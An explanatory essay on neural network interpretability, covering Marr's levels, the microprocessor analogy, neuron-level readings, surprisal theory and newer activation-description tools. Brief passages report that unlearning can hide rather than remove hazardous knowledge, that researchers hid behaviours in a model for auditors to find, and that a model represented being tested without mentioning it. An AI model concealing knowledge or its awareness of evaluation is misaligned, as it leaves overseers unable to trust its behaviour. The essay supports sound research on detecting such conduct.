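$$P(m \mid c) \propto P(c \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose the cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "mild" becomes "zvyq" and "milk" becomes "zvyx". An imperfect decoder receives the code for "She poured the mild", and treats the final q as 99 times as likely to stand for d as for k. But "milk" may be a thousand times as common as "mild" after these words. The odds in favour of "mild" are then 99 to 1,000, so the decoder gives the right answer a probability of only 9 per cent. It would almost certainly have decoded "milk" correctly in the same sentence.

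So the prediction doesn't quite follow from the task alone. For a perfect decoder, q can only stand for d, so it makes no difference how common "milk" is. The explanation also needs the assumption that the model's process is inexact, though it doesn't need to specify the process.

This assumption also helps explain later results. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length in writing before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and needed fewer tokens of reasoning, when the answer was probable. Suppose that written reasoning raises the decoder's figure from 99 to 100,000. The odds for "mild" become 100 to 1, so the preference for probable text remains but rarely changes the answer. GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to what current models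 can do, even if the reason for the pattern still holds.

A theory of the task can also provide a standard for judging answers. For instance, the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't must add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules like this one, and its errors resembled people's. Ku and colleagues suggest using these errors to identify behaviour that needs an explanation at another level, since the rules can be used to detect an error but not to explain what caused it.

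Sometimes a model's errors suggest its algorithm. Ku and colleagues describe models that process both images and text. These models easily find an object that differs from all the others in one respect, but when the target is a combination, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, they do worse as the number of objects grows. They also make mistakes like reporting a red circle when the picture shows a red square and a blue circle. Ku and colleagues infer that the models represent colour and shape separately and process many objects at once. The errors support these two assumptions only as a pair, much as Anderson would have expected. A model that represented colour and shape separately but processed one object at a time would be unlikely to combine one object's colour with another's shape.

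A network can also retain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined language models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. The models scored worse on tests of that knowledge, but most of the methods appeared to hide it rather than remove it, a difference that could not be detected from the test scores alone.

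### Starting from the hardware

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of its roughly 3,500 transistors running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain, and compare their findings with the chip's known design.

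One method was to remove transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest, fewer than 400, affected only some of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, but because one game may need a job that the others don't, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although this reveals little about what they do. A method that summarises activity across the whole chip did better, and picked up the chip's clock and the signal that separates reading from writing. But none of the methods recovered the explanation an engineer would give, which is that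 the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and carries them out with registers and an arithmetic unit, both built from logic gates.

The natural objection to the analogy is that brains differ from microprocessors in relevant ways. Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, and the games are stored in memory outside the chip, so no study of the chip alone could find Donkey Kong. The brain's abilities, by contrast, depend on its own connections, and some of its regions are specialised. Losing one neuron also rarely matters, whereas losing one transistor often stops the chip, so methods that average over many cells may suit brains better. Three games are also a very small sample of behaviour for inferring that a part is specialised. Jonas and Kording accepted that brains and processors differ greatly, but thought that methods meant for the brain should still work on a much simpler system.

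Training puts the ability to do a task into an artificial neural network's weights, as learning presumably does in the brain. But a language model also follows instructions in its prompt, and will translate a paragraph or write a program depending on what the user asks. In that respect the prompt is a little like the game, and someone who studied only the weights would miss it.

Knowing all the wiring hasn't been enough in biology either. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but they haven't been able to explain its behavior from the map (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

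Researchers can also mistake chance results for explanations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 50,000 places and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the plausible explanations that researchers have obtained for networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

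Better statistics would have prevented the mistake about the salmon, but they would not have helped much with the chip, because the effect there was real. Removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong and left another game running, but it would have been a mistake to take this as a description of what those transistors are for.

### Can researchers read a network neuron by neuron?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, thinks the parts of a neural network are much easier to understand than most of his colleagues assumed. A well-known obstacle was that single neurons, the units in a network's layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to animals' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed objects, because it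 also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

By 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With newer tools, he estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he puts the figure at roughly 90 per cent for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. He warns that the number depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single job.

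If Cammarata is right, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to find a network's variables. But that would not show that hardware alone can explain a network. "Detects pointed objects" is a claim about what a neuron represents, and Cammarata supports such claims with facts about how the network uses the neuron. He and a colleague once argued that a set of dog neurons in an image network held hidden information about cars. He now rejects that reading because no later neuron uses the combination. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise examines what neurons do within circuits as well as what activates them.

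Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such descriptions of individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with one that represents socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. A list of what each neuron does would greatly help in the search for dangerous combinations, but it would not show that there are none.

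Even incomplete descriptions can be useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

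### Where do researchers draw the lines?

Researchers who apply Marr's scheme to neural networks define its levels differently, and whether any of this counts as explanation at one level depends on the definition used.

| Scheme | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed, for the whole DQN program | Choosing actions that maximise reward | The method of learning | The network and other choices about software |
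| He and colleagues | What the system does and under what constraints, studied through behaviour and Bayesian models | Decoding, reverse-engineering algorithms, the geometry of activations | What single units respond to, where functions are located, interventions on circuits |
| Ku and colleagues | The training objective and the ideal solution | Errors, similarity judgments and associations in behaviour | Units, circuits, the geometry of activations |

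Davies and Khakzar object that Hamrick and Mohamed's scheme describes how a network learns but not what it has learned. They also point out that its algorithmic level contains algorithms but no representations. They find this understandable, because activations must be interpreted before anyone can read representations from them.

He et al. treat the geometry of activations, such as the circles in the networks that learned modular addition, as evidence about representations, and so assign it to the algorithmic level. Ku et al. assign it to the implementation level. Both choices are reasonable, because the circle is a pattern in the network's activations and also the way the network represents numbers. This is one reason to agree with Ku et al. that networks blur the lower two levels. Both schemes largely leave out the physical processor, perhaps because the same weights can run on different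 chips with nearly the same results.

The labels matter more when they reveal a question that nobody has asked. He and colleagues think that most research on interpreting networks has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. In their example, a researcher looking for the circuits that make a model deceive people would first need to decide what counts as deception in a model. A model that gives a false answer because it has learned something false is different from one that represents the truth and asserts the opposite. An intervention might switch off the false answers in both cases, but the circuit alone would not show which of them was deception, and Marr had made the same kind of point about edges.

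### Do language models show how people process language?

Language models now match people's behaviour closely enough in some respects that researchers disagree about whether they also reveal people's algorithms. Much of the evidence concerns how long people take to read a word. According to surprisal theory, the effort increases with how unexpected the word is in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

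A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers usually take these probabilities from a language model. Richard Futrell and colleagues argued in 2020 that surprisal theory is "representation-agnostic", because its formula includes the word and its context but not how anyone represents the sentence.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that something has to calculate the probabilities, and that different models calculate them differently. They compared three models of similar size on 3,085 sentences that people had completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a…". The final predictions of two of the models, Pythia and GPT-2, correlated at 0.92 with each other, but Pythia's correlated at only 0.425 with people's.

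The experimenters then applied each model's output step to its earlier layers, as though each were the last. In Pythia, the probability of the words people chose rose gradually from layer to layer. In GPT-2 and the third model, RoBERTa, it changed sharply at the last layer. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that the models are algorithmically distinct and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable.

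This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for Pythia and GPT-2. The test decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's code, so a sudden jump at the end could mean that the earlier layers store the same information in a different form. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues themselves attribute Pythia's pattern mostly to the geometry of its embeddings. The case for a difference in process is better for RoBERTa, which learned by filling gaps using the words on both sides, while the other two use only the preceding words. Still, their main objection does not depend on this experiment. If two models assign the same probabilities, surprisal theory makes the same predictions with either, so a successful prediction can't show which model's procedure resembles a person's. Futrell's claim about the formula can be true for the same reason.

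In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics of their view that language models can inform linguistics. One critic, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading every text ever written, and sees no reason to expect what happens in their brains to correspond to what happens in ours. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both catch prey they can't see, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Two other critics, Nair and Phillips, accept that language models help predict which sentences people find difficult, but distinguish this from identifying the mental steps involved.

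Futrell and Mahowald are more confident that the mechanisms will converge. They rely partly on the contravariance principle, which holds that there are fewer ways to do a harder task, so two systems that both succeed at it are likely to work alike. Anderson made a similar assumption when he based rational analysis on problems with a largely unique best solution. Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, because language divides into very distinct subproblems, each of which could presumably have several solutions. Futrell and Mahowald answer that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together more than this suggests. They also cite vision, where artificial networks and the brain have striking similarities.

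Futrell and Mahowald add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could examine. That seems right, but the scientists would be learning about another way to catch prey, and they would be wrong to conclude that dolphins sense electric fields. Futrell and Mahowald mostly make a compatible claim, that language models can generate hypotheses about people. Testing such a hypothesis still requires evidence about people, such as their reaction times or brain activity, and a match between the model's behaviour and people's is not enough to establish it.

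### Partial explanations in practice

Companies that build language models cannot wait for these disputes to end. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could help to solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

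Behaviour alone is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who reads only its outputs may miss more. After a model has done something it shouldn't have, investigators want to know what information it was acting on, and they can often make progress on this without a full account of its circuits.

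One of the newer tools turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation $h$ in words, and the other learns to recover the activation from the description:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

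Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

That corroboration is important because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable. The two copies could in principle converge on wording that lets them recover the activation but means something else to a human reader. But the descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested.

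Even an accurate description of a network's activations covers only part of the algorithmic level. For the small network that adds two prices, "the first price is 3 and the second is 4" would be enough to reconstruct the hidden activations perfectly, but it would also fit a network that subtracts. Similarly, the tool can report a user's likely occupation when the model's activations contain it, but researchers would still need an intervention to find out whether the occupation affected the answer.

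A description can therefore give investigators a specific hypothesis to test, which they often lack. A description that mentions nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, since the tool may have left something out. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to deploy, improve and evaluate methods that monitor models by inspecting their activations directly.
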